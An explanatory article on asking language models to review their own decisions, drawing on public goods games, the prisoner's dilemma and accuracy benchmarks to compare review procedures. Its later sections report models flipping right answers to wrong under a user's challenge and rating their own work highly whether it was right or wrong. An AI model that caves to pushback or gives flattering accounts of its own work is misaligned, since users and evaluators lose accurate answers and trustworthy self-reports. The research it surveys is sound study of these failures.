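# Asking a language model to review its own decision: effects on choices in games and other strategic tasks

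## What self-review is and how games test it

Self-review is a prompting technique in which a large language model answers a question or chooses an action, then is told to review what it wrote and answer again. Developers add this step to software agents because they expect the second answer to be better. When several parties interact, though, people can disagree about what counts as better, so researchers use simple games with exact payoffs to see what the step does.

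In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave one such game to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The prompt placed the model in a group of four players with 100 points each. The model could contribute its points to a group project (Option A) or keep them (Option B), and it nearly always chose A. Li and Shirado left that answer in the conversation and added, "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." In most runs the model then chose B. The contribution rate fell by more than half, although the rules were the same and no other player had moved.

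### What counts as self-review

In that exchange A is the first answer and B the revised answer. Papers also call the step reflection, self-critique, self-refinement or self-correction.

The mechanics are simple. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, treat it as a function f that turns a prompt p into an answer a. A review step has to hand the first answer back to the model along with a review instruction r:

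a₁ = f(p), then a₂ = f(p, a₁, r).

Ordinary code around the model, called a harness, does the pasting. Van Duijn and colleagues leave open whether "self-reflection" should be attributed to the model or the harness. The most useful part of the formula for anyone building the step is r, because it shows that the revised answer depends on the wording of the review instruction as well as on the quality of the first answer.

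Chain of thought, unlike self-review, is written reasoning that a model produces before its first answer. Li and Shirado tested it separately on the same game. In one five-step run, GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and then of keeping, compared them, and considered uncertainty and its own interest before naming an option. Self-review records a second answer after the first, so an evaluator can count how often the answer changed and in which direction, which isn't possible with the single answer from a chain-of-thought run.

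Reasoning models blur the line between making a decision and reviewing it. Developers train these models to reason at length before they answer, and many of them check their own work along the way without being prompted. According to van Duijn and colleagues, this habit arose spontaneously when DeepSeek trained its R1 models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed a small model of this family sentence by sentence through a game of many rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. In round 14, before giving its first answer, the model wrote that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds. It then wrote several sentences beginning "Wait", returning to the history each time. Around the 34th sentence it concluded that the opponent had cooperated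 every time, and within about five more sentences its probability of choosing the selfish option rose sharply and stayed high.

Unprompted checking of this kind can also lead a model to abandon a correct conclusion. Against an opponent that copied the model's previous move, the model had often misidentified the opponent by the end of a round. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning and then backtracked.

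When a reasoning model is prompted to review its answer, it may already have checked that answer several times. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found only modest gains from review in the strongest models they tested. They suggest that these models either start with good answers or already correct themselves while reasoning.

Critique by another model also falls outside the definition. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call it cross-model correction and rule it out as a test of whether a model can improve its own answers. Any gain might come from what the second model knows.

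The same worry applies to information from any other source, so it matters what the model receives between its two answers. In unaided self-review, which the literature calls "intrinsic self-correction", it receives only the instruction to review. The opening example was unaided, because the model had to work out for itself the "outcomes" mentioned in the instruction. Outside feedback is information the model did not produce, such as the result of a test run or a game, or a verifier's verdict. Li and Shirado also ran a ten-round version of their game, in which a message after each round gave the model its earnings and the number of other players who had contributed. In one sample message, the model was the only contributor and finished with 50 points. A model that switches to keeping after that message has new information about its group, which a model that switches after a bare request to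 reflect does not have. An evaluator who lumps the two cases together will attribute the effect of the feedback to the review.

### Tasks where the payoff depends on other players

Much of the research on self-review uses problems such as school arithmetic. For example, four trays of two dozen cookies shared among 16 people come to six each, regardless of what anyone else answers. In strategic tasks, such as bidding, negotiating and the small games economists use to study cooperation, the value of a choice depends on what others choose.

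The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, either to cooperate (help the pair at a cost to oneself) or to defect (favour oneself). With a common set of numbers the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3 each | Player 1 gets 0, Player 2 gets 5 |
| Player 1 defects | Player 1 gets 5, Player 2 gets 0 | 1 each |

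Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, give the standard names for the payoffs: the reward R for mutual cooperation (3 here), the sucker's payoff S (0), the temptation T (5) and the punishment P (1). The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S.

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a strictly dominant action, meaning one that earns more than the alternative whatever the others do. The same is true for Player 2. If both players defect for this reason, they earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by keeping resources or betraying the others, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does.

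Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If one player switches from mutual defection to cooperation, that player's payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be a poor outcome for every player.

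Some games have more than one stable outcome. If the temptation payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is lowered from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation is then stable, because a player who defected would fall from 3 to 2, but mutual defection is stable too. Whether a player should cooperate depends on what it expects the other to do, so reviewing the rules cannot settle the choice.

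The case for defecting is also weaker in a repeated game, where the same players meet over several rounds and can respond to earlier moves. Suppose another round follows each one with probability δ, and the opponent cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. Always cooperating earns 3/(1 − δ) on average. Always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating therefore earns at least as much when δ is one half or higher. Li and Shirado's prompts describe future interaction only as "uncertain", so even a purely selfish player could not be sure that the one-round argument applied.

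### The public goods game

The opening example is a public goods game, a social dilemma for more than two players. The experimenter doubles whatever the players contribute and splits the result equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. A contribution of 100 points becomes 200, so each player receives 50. The contributor loses 50 points overall, but the other three gain 50 each, so the group is 100 points better off.

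The loss of 50 is the same however many others contribute:

| Others who contribute | Payoff if you contribute | Payoff if you keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping is thus strictly dominant in a single round, and the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, which leaves everyone at 100. If all four contribute, each gets 200. If three contribute and one free-rides, the free-rider gets 250 and the contributors get 150 each.

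### Better by whose measure

At least four yardsticks apply to a revised decision, and they need not agree. Suppose that the other three players contribute, and that self-review moves the model from contributing to keeping:

| | First answer: contribute | Revised answer: keep |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own payoff | 200 | 250 |
| Payoff of each other player | 200 | 150 |
| Group total | 800 | 700 |

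Own payoff has risen by 50, group payoff has fallen by 100, and an equal division has become an unequal one.

Self-review is usually judged by whether it makes answers more correct, but a choice in these games is correct only relative to a stated goal. Switching from contributing to keeping points corrects a mistake if the model was told to earn as many points as possible in a single round, but introduces one if it was told to maximise the group's total. Li and Shirado's prompt stated no goal. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told each model to maximise its own points in a three-player public goods game. As in the four-player game, a contributor got back half of what it put in. GPT-4o kept its points about 80% of the time, against 4% in Li and Shirado's trials before any review. The stated goal probably explains part of that gap, but the set-ups differed in other ways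 (Tewolde and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for a chain of thought), so it is hard to say how much.

The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, both reasoning and non-reasoning, defected in nearly every one-round dilemma. Adding a review step to one of them under the same instruction could therefore reduce cooperation very little. GPT-4o's generous first answers reflect an older model and a prompt that set no goal.

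When a task has no clear right answer, a model changing its answer is weak evidence that it considered the answer carefully. Stav and colleagues tested self-review on Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a clue and a partner guesses which words it points to. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell. The other four models scored higher with review than without.

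A player's own payoff depends on who else is playing. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in games like these, an agent's performance can be measured only relative to some population. In one of their public goods simulations, where players could sign contracts to pay one another, the model Qwen3-30B ranked second of six when all six were equally common. After the higher-earning models had become more common and the rest less common, it ranked second from last.

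Group payoff is the sum of all players' payoffs, and it can move in the opposite direction from a player's own payoff in actual play as well as in theory. Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in groups of four that played ten rounds. In mixed groups, the o1 players tended to earn more, at least in the early rounds, because they kept their points while GPT-4o contributed. Yet each additional o1 player lowered the group's total. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. (These totals appear to be gains over the starting points, for which the maximum is 4,000.) The study compares two models rather than one model before and after review, but it shows the same conflict between own payoff and group payoff. Group payoff also leaves out people outside the game, and Li and Shirado note that cooperation among malicious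 actors can make everyone else worse off.

Honesty and fairness concern how a player treats the others, which the total payoff may not reflect. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 points with a partner who has no say. GPT-4o gave away exactly half in 99% of trials. If a review step had led it to give nothing, the pair's total would still have been 100 points, and only a measure of fairness would have shown the change. Honesty becomes relevant when players can talk. Suppose the model in the public goods game had promised the other three players that it would contribute. If it then switched to keeping, the payoffs would be the same as in the table above, but it would also have misled the players who relied on its promise.

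The table also assumes that only one player revises. A developer who builds a review step into an agent may well run many copies of it with the same review prompt. If all four players are copies and all switch from contributing to keeping, each falls from 200 points to 100, so the revision hurts each player as well as the group. If the developer had tested the step on a single copy against three players who always contribute, they would have recorded a gain of 50 points each time the copy switched.

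## Four ways to make a model review its own decision

A developer can build a review step in four main ways, which differ in how often the harness calls the model and in what the context (the text the model receives) contains when the model makes its revised choice. The simplest is to ask again. Researchers published the best-known versions of the other three in 2023 and 2024, using models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and agent builders still use the same components. A 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues includes a "self-reflection harness" and chain of thought among five styles of interaction for agents.

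A single round of the four-player public goods game can illustrate all four methods. As before, Option A is to contribute and Option B is to keep, and the model's first answer is A. The replies are hypothetical.

### Ask again

1. Send the model the rules and the question. It returns a first answer.
2. Append that answer and a request to reconsider, then send everything back. The model returns a revised answer.

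One way is to ask the model for a decision, then ask it to review that decision and answer again. This takes two calls, plus one for each further review. Kamoi and colleagues call it direct refinement, because the model revises without first writing separate feedback. Li and Shirado used this method in their experiment. In a game with two choices, the request could be as short as "Review your choice, then answer A or B." Some versions also ask the model to judge whether its first answer was correct. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, asked "Is your previous response correct?" and had the model reply yes or no before giving its final answer.

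If the first reply was just the letter A, the second call has no reasoning to check. The model solves the problem again, with a hint that its first answer may need changing, and any improvement may come from the extra thinking alone. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash school maths problems, it answered without showing intermediate steps and got 37.3% right. Asking it to evaluate its answer critically raised that to 88.1%, but a chain-of-thought prompt without any review reached 93.1%. A developer who wants the model to review its reasoning should therefore ask for reasoning in the first call.

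### Criticise, then rewrite

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, separated finding faults from fixing them. One model does both jobs, with a different prompt for each:

1. Send the task. The model returns a first answer.
2. Send the task and the answer, and ask only for faults. The model returns a criticism.
3. Send the task, the answer and the criticism, and ask for a rewrite. The model returns a revised answer.
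4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies. Each criticism call receives the task and the latest draft. Each rewrite call also receives every earlier draft and criticism, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

One round takes three calls and each further round takes two more. Madaan and colleagues allowed up to four rounds, or nine calls. The loop can end after two calls if the model finds nothing to fix in its first answer.

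Their shortest prompts, for making computer code more readable, separate criticism from revision. They first ask the model for one suggestion and add, "Don't fix the code, just give a suggestion." Their second prompt ends, "Now fix the code." For the game, the two prompts could be "Name one fault in this choice, but do not choose again yet" and "Use the criticism to choose A or B."

Most of the other prompts contained worked examples of criticism that named a specific fault and proposed a specific change. Specific criticism improved scores greatly on some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. When it sped up programs, the corresponding scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

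The choice to contribute has no fault that anyone can measure, as a slow program does. The model could write that contributing leaves the contributor 50 points worse off, or that all four players do worse if everyone keeps than if everyone contributes. Both statements are specific and true, but the first supports switching to B and the second supports staying with A. Unless the developer has supplied a standard for judging the choice, the model picks one when it decides which statement to write. The separate criticism at least leaves a record of the standard that went into the final call.

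That record is also the first place to look when the procedure fails. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures on programming and maths tasks. In 33% of them, the criticism misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. Only 6% occurred because the model applied good criticism incorrectly.

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as test-time scaling, which means using more computation when the model answers rather than during training. The loop needs no change to the model, so a developer can add it to almost any agent.

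### Reflect on an outcome and try again

The first two procedures can run before the agent acts. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) instead has the agent act, observe the result and write itself a lesson for the next attempt. The design has an actor that makes decisions, an evaluator that scores them, a self-reflection model that writes the lessons, and a memory that stores them.

1. Send the actor the task and any stored lessons. It acts, which may take one call or dozens.
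2. Have the evaluator score the attempt. If the attempt passes, stop.
3. If it fails, send the self-reflection model the record of the attempt, the score and the earlier lessons. It writes a new lesson.
4. Store the lesson, reset the task and return to step 1.

The evaluator does not have to be a language model. For simulated household tasks, Shinn and colleagues tried a simple rule that flagged an attempt if the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating one action with the same result. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and the harness ran them. With a code-based evaluator, a single decision takes three model calls, one each for the attempt, the lesson and the second attempt. If a language model scores both attempts, the decision takes five.

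In one household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, failed to use the lamp and had nothing else to try. It then wrote that it should have found the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went straight to desk 1 and succeeded.

Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the agent needed a written lesson or could just reread its last attempt. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, adding the lesson improved accuracy by 8 percentage points over rereading alone. They kept only one to three lessons to fit within the models' context limits.

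The developer who sets the evaluator's pass mark influences what the model learns. Suppose the model contributes in the public goods game and nobody else does, so it ends with 50 points and the others with 150 each. If passing requires the model to finish with at least its original 100 points, the attempt fails, and the model might write the lesson, "Nobody else contributed, so next time I should keep my points." If passing requires the group to finish with more than its original 400 points, the attempt passes with 500 and the model writes no lesson.

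Games with other players raise a further problem. In the household tasks, the harness could put the mug back and start again. It can't reset other players' memories, so if the same group plays again, the second attempt is really the next round of a repeated game. (Some methods for repeated games also calculate how much more a different move would have earned.)

The smart-home agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses a version of Reflexion that reviews its actions more often. An evaluator scores every action, and the agent writes a plan whenever the score is zero. It keeps at most three plans in memory, dropping the oldest first. Reviewing this often makes sense when a device has just failed to switch on. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cooperates against a defector gets zero, the same rule would produce a new plan after a single betrayal, even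 if cooperation was likely to score well over the whole game.

### Sample several answers, criticise each, then choose

Asking a model the same question again can suggest that its previous answer was wrong. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, tried to reduce this hint by collecting all the first answers separately:

1. Send the same task K times. No call receives any of the other answers.
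2. For each answer, send the task and that answer, and ask for a critique.
3. Put the task, all K answers and all K critiques into one context, and ask for a final answer.

This method requires the model to write 2K + 1 replies, or nine with the four samples Li and colleagues used in their main experiments. The critique request can be simple. One of theirs was "Please critique your responses", and another told the model not to add unnecessary apologies.

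The separation is incomplete because the final context repeats the question after each critique. The model doesn't see the hint when it produces its candidate answers, but the hint could still affect its final choice.

In the game, the four samples might be A, A, A and B. Li and colleagues found that without critiques, the model mostly chose the majority answer among its candidates, which here would be A. With critiques it did so less often, so a strong argument for B could lead it to choose B. The samples also show the developer roughly how often the model contributes without review, which the other procedures don't show in a single run.

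### What each procedure costs

| Procedure | Calls for one review | What the context of the last call adds to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 2 | First answer and a request |
| Criticise, then rewrite | 3 | First answer and its criticism |
| Reflect on an outcome | 3, or 5 if a model scores both attempts | Lesson from the failed attempt |
| Sample, criticise, choose | 9 with four samples | Four answers and four critiques |

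These counts are for a single decision, and they understate the differences in compute because later calls have longer contexts. A reasoning model may also check its work at length within each call without being asked.

Instead of paying for review, a developer who can afford nine calls could collect nine separate answers and take a majority vote, a method known as self-consistency. Huang, Chen and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that a fair evaluation should compare review with alternatives that cost the same. A vote can't make a model consider something that all nine answers missed, but it avoids any influence from a review prompt.

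### How to word the request

Liu and colleagues collected ten review prompts from six papers. Some of them are close to neutral, while others state or imply that the first answer is wrong:

| Wording | What it suggests about the first answer |
|---|---|
| "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." | It may be right or wrong |
| "Please carefully examine the previous responses for correctness" | It needs checking |
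| "Please review and critique your previous response." | It has something to criticise |
| "What's the problem with the above answer?" | It has a problem |
| "Reflect on your incorrect solution." | It is wrong |

They then tested several wordings of their own on questions from a US medical exam. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the first prompt did not ask for a chain of thought:

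| Review request, in paraphrase | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 62.1 | 55.6 | 36.1 |
| Is it correct? | 55.1 | 51.2 | 30.9 |
| Is it wrong? | 52.5 | 45.8 | 29.8 |
| Is it correct or wrong? | 59.2 | 49.4 | 29.2 |
| Change it or keep it? | 59.8 | 52.1 | 30.7 |
| Evaluate it critically and revise if needed | 63.7 | 43.4 | 33.3 |

Asking whether the answer was wrong did more damage than asking whether it was correct, in all three models. The request for a critical evaluation was the best wording for GPT-4o-mini and the worst for Gemini, although Gemini's results with it varied widely between runs. All three are small models from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a prompt tuned on one model may not suit another.

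Huang and colleagues found a similar effect with GPT-4-Turbo. Without review, the model answered 84% of 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge correctly. After one review, accuracy fell to 81.5% with the neutral wording in the first row of the earlier table, and to 74.5% with a prompt that asked the model to decide whether its answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems. Huang and colleagues suggest that when the wrong options look plausible, a review prompt can bias a model towards one of them.

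In the public goods game, the model chooses between A and B, so telling it that its choice is faulty amounts to recommending the other option. A neutral request could read, "Your choice may or may not be the best one. Check it, then answer A or B." A developer can also name a standard to check against, such as fairness to the other players, regardless of how strongly the request hints at a fault.

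### Context, passes and stopping

A review in the same context lets the model see its earlier reasoning, along with any hints in the conversation. A fresh context removes the hints, but the developer may leave out something important, such as the agent's promise to another player that it would contribute.

The evidence on which works better is mixed. Li and colleagues compared their separate samples with sequential ones, in which each new answer followed the earlier ones. They report no significant difference, but on one set of questions, accuracy without critiques was 80.8% with separate samples and 69.7% with sequential ones. With critiques, the gap was smaller, at 76.2% against 71.9%.

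Extra rounds usually add less and less. In Madaan and colleagues' tests, the average score for speeding up programs rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one round, then to 27.9 after two and 28.8 after three. When they asked for acronyms, a later draft could improve in one respect and get worse in another, so they scored the drafts instead of assuming the last was best. A choice between two options leaves no room for gradual improvement. If the model switches at every review, its final answer depends on whether the developer chose an odd or even number of rounds.

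The loop also needs a stopping rule. Letting the model decide when to stop is easy but unreliable. When asked for criticism on maths problems, ChatGPT said "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, even though the example in the prompt began by stating that there was an error. Li and colleagues asked a model to rate its own understanding from −5 to 5, and it usually gave itself 4 or 5 whether all ten of its sampled answers were right or all ten were wrong.

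Review works better with an outside check, where one exists. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests from their programming agent but kept reflection, it could no longer determine when a program was finished and made harmful edits. It solved 52% of a set of hard problems, compared with 60% without any review and 68% with both tests and reflection.

Some experiments stop the review loop as soon as the model's answer matches the known correct one. Huang et al. and Kamoi et al. both object to this because a deployed agent has no answer key, and because stopping there keeps the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In the public goods game, the closest equivalent to an answer key is the payoff, which is known only after everyone has moved.

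Li and colleagues suggest using agreement between samples to decide whether to review. If several separate answers agree, review is unlikely to help, so the harness can skip it. In the game, four separate answers of A would end the process after four calls. This saves money, but a model can consistently choose an option that doesn't serve the developer's goal.

Finally, the model must be able to keep its first answer. Madaan and colleagues' procedure for dialogue picked the highest-scoring reply from all rounds except the first, so the original reply could never be chosen. One of their examples for rewriting reviews included praise for a draft as being as negative as possible, followed by the comment that "there is always room for more" and a request for another attempt. Such a request may be harmless when the aim is a more extreme review, but in a game it would force the model to change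 its move.

Telling a model that it can keep its answer doesn't guarantee a sensible choice either. Liu and colleagues offered models two numbered options, to change the answer "to a better one" or to keep it. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 60.5% on school maths, but by only about two points on the medical questions. Placing "change" first and describing the new answer as better may have encouraged unnecessary changes, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. For the game, it would be safer to tell the model that it may repeat its first choice, and the harness should accept a second A as a complete answer.

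## When a second look corrects mistakes

Arithmetic problems and factual questions have right answers, so an evaluator can mark a model's first and revised answers against the same answer key. Review has helped if more of the revised answers than of the first answers are right.

### The break-even condition

Let a be the accuracy of the first answers. Let h be the harm rate (the share of right first answers that review makes wrong) and r the repair rate (the share of wrong first answers that review makes right). Then:

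revised accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)r − ah, so review helps only if (1 − a)r is greater than ah.

Suppose h = 0.05 and r = 0.15, so the model is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one:

| First accuracy | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 | 0.79 |
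| 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09 | 0.47 |

The harm and repair rates are the same in both rows. Accuracy falls in the first row because the model starts with four right answers for every wrong one, so it has many more chances to do harm than to make repairs. With these rates, the gains and losses cancel out when the initial accuracy is a = r/(r + h) = 0.75.

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) writes the same condition as r > h × a/(1 − a), where r is the share of wrong answers that review corrects, h is the harm rate (the share of correct answers that review makes wrong), and a is the accuracy of the first answers. The multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 when the first answers are 75% accurate and 19 when they are 95% accurate. At 95%, if the harm rate is above 1/19, or about 5.3%, review lowers accuracy even if it fixes every mistake.

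*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models, and two of its results show how much starting accuracy matters. Llama 3.1 8B began with 17.4% accuracy on school maths problems, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B began with 89.3% on yes/no reading questions. Both corrected 35% of their wrong answers on review. The 8B model gained 25.5 percentage points overall, even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. The 70B model made that mistake on only 5.4% of its right answers, but it had so few wrong answers to correct that its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

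If a developer repeats the review and both rates stay the same, the formula applies again in each round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses this recursion, with different names for the rates, to explain why accuracy levels off over many rounds. Accuracy approaches r/(r + h) regardless of where it starts. In the example, the model at 80% drops to 79%, then 78.2%, and the model at 40% climbs to 47%, then 52.6%, until both are near 75%. Real rates may not stay constant, however. When *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes, the information gained fell to almost nothing after the first revision.

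### The early dispute

The first reports, in 2023, were encouraging. When GPT-4 criticised and rewrote its dialogue replies using Madaan and colleagues' procedure, its score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) notes that the procedure produced large gains on tasks judged by preference and more modest gains on reasoning. Other researchers also reported gains on reasoning, including about 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and about 15 points on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

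Huang and colleagues traced those reasoning gains to the use of an answer key to stop the review loop. They ran the loop with that rule and then without it:

| Model and questions | First answer | Review stopped by answer key | One round of unaided review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 |
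| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 |

When the review uses the answer key, no correct answers are changed to wrong ones, so accuracy can't fall. Without the key, accuracy fell in all four cases, and GPT-3.5's score on everyday knowledge questions halved.

These totals don't show how many mistakes GPT-4 corrected, but Reitich worked out the possible range. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 maths problems right at first and 183 after review, so it must have changed eight more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. It could have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17, so its correction rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. To measure that rate, an evaluator has to record which answers changed.

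Some other gains came from weak first prompts. In one of Madaan and colleagues' tasks, the model had to write text using a given list of words. They reported that review raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang and colleagues found that the review prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without any review, and adding review lowered the score to 75.1.

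In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found the same two problems across the literature. Shinn and colleagues had reported a well-known improvement on questions that combine facts from several documents, but the feedback in their experiment came from comparing the model's answer with the correct one. In other studies, researchers asked a model to make its reply less harmful when the original prompt had not asked for a harmless one. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown unaided review working on general tasks under fair conditions. They identified the criticism step as the bottleneck, because models could usually improve an answer when given reliable feedback but struggled to produce it themselves.

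They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. If it has to combine four numbers to make 24, it can calculate whether its expression equals 24.

Li and colleagues removed the answer key and sampled the first answers separately, and still got mixed results. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, review raised GPT-3.5's score on an automatic measure of answer quality from 66.8 to 72.8. On HotpotQA, the set of multi-document questions that Shinn and colleagues had used, review lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 76.2%.

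To find out why, Li and colleagues sorted the HotpotQA questions by how many of the model's sampled answers were right. In a version of the test with ten samples per question, some deliberately made wrong, review stopped helping once about 20% of the samples were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. This fits the break-even condition if harder questions have a higher ratio of repairs to harm. The cut-offs may not apply to other models.

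### Right answers abandoned under challenge

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which a model answered a multiple-choice or yes/no question and a simulated user then challenged the answer. Across ten models, seven tasks and five challenges, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average.

The models showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. All ten were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, yet all ten lost accuracy. GPT-4, for instance, started with an average accuracy of 88.4%, then changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Based on those averages, changing right answers lowered its accuracy by about 9 points, while changing wrong ones could have raised it by at most 3.5. The gain was probably smaller, because a model can replace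 one wrong multiple-choice option with another. Laban and colleagues measured a net drop of 6.4 points.

Scores fell by an average of 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" In the second challenge, the user expresses disagreement, so some of the drop comes from the model deferring to the user rather than checking poorly. Although these models are from 2023, a developer who words a review request as an objection is creating similar conditions to this experiment.

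### Results for newer models

Later tests have been more favourable to self-review. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares eleven correction methods on maths, everyday knowledge and programming. It uses about 100 questions from each of seven datasets, and the main results are averages over several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Madaan and colleagues' procedure raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH, a harder set of problems, but added only about one percentage point on everyday knowledge.

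A chain-of-thought prompt with no review did just as well on GSM8K (92.0%) but worse on MATH (72.6%). The choice of method also mattered. Shinn and colleagues' design lowered GSM8K accuracy by 18.8 points without outside tools and raised it by 3.4 points with them.

The most striking gain in CorrectBench, on a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, is also the least reliable. The same criticise-and-rewrite procedure raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%, but GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The lower starting score suggests that many first answers failed for reasons other than scientific errors, and review may only have fixed their format.

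Review by current frontier models still introduces errors. In *SIRIS* (2026), models had to judge whether recommendations based on a flawed simulator still held. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its judgements, it corrected 31 and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two correct judgements.

### Whether stronger models repair less

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separated self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the mistake and correcting it. The test used 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and three older models:

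| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Errors detected | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Errors repaired | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |

The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. According to Li, stronger models avoid simple slips, so the errors they do make are harder to fix. By the models' own classification, calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

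Repairing an error also didn't always depend on detecting it. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only a tenth of its errors but repaired almost three tenths, presumably because it solved the problem again and happened to get it right. Telling each model where it had located the mistake didn't reliably help. Repair rates fell for GPT-3.5 and Claude, while DeepSeek repaired eight errors instead of five.

DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the evidence for the paradox is weak. The 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which overlaps with both of the others. Li also gave the models only their wrong answers to correct, so the experiment has no harm rate and can't show whether review would have raised overall accuracy. The results do show that review could lower an accurate model's score by spoiling only a few right answers. DeepSeek repaired five answers, so its score would have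 fallen if it had spoiled more than five of its 470 right ones, or about 1%. GPT-3.5 repaired 45, so its score would have fallen only if it had spoiled more than 45 of its 332 right ones, or nearly 14%.

Stav and colleagues tested newer models and counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right. Dividing the first count by the number of right first answers gives the harm rate, and dividing the second by the number of wrong first answers gives the repair rate. The logic puzzles in the table below are SAT problems, in which the model must find true/false values that satisfy a formula. These are hard to solve but easy to check. The other tasks are the open-ended part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

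| Model | Logic puzzles: first accuracy | Repair rate | Harm rate | Reasoning tasks: first accuracy | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 6% | 17% | 15% | 24% |
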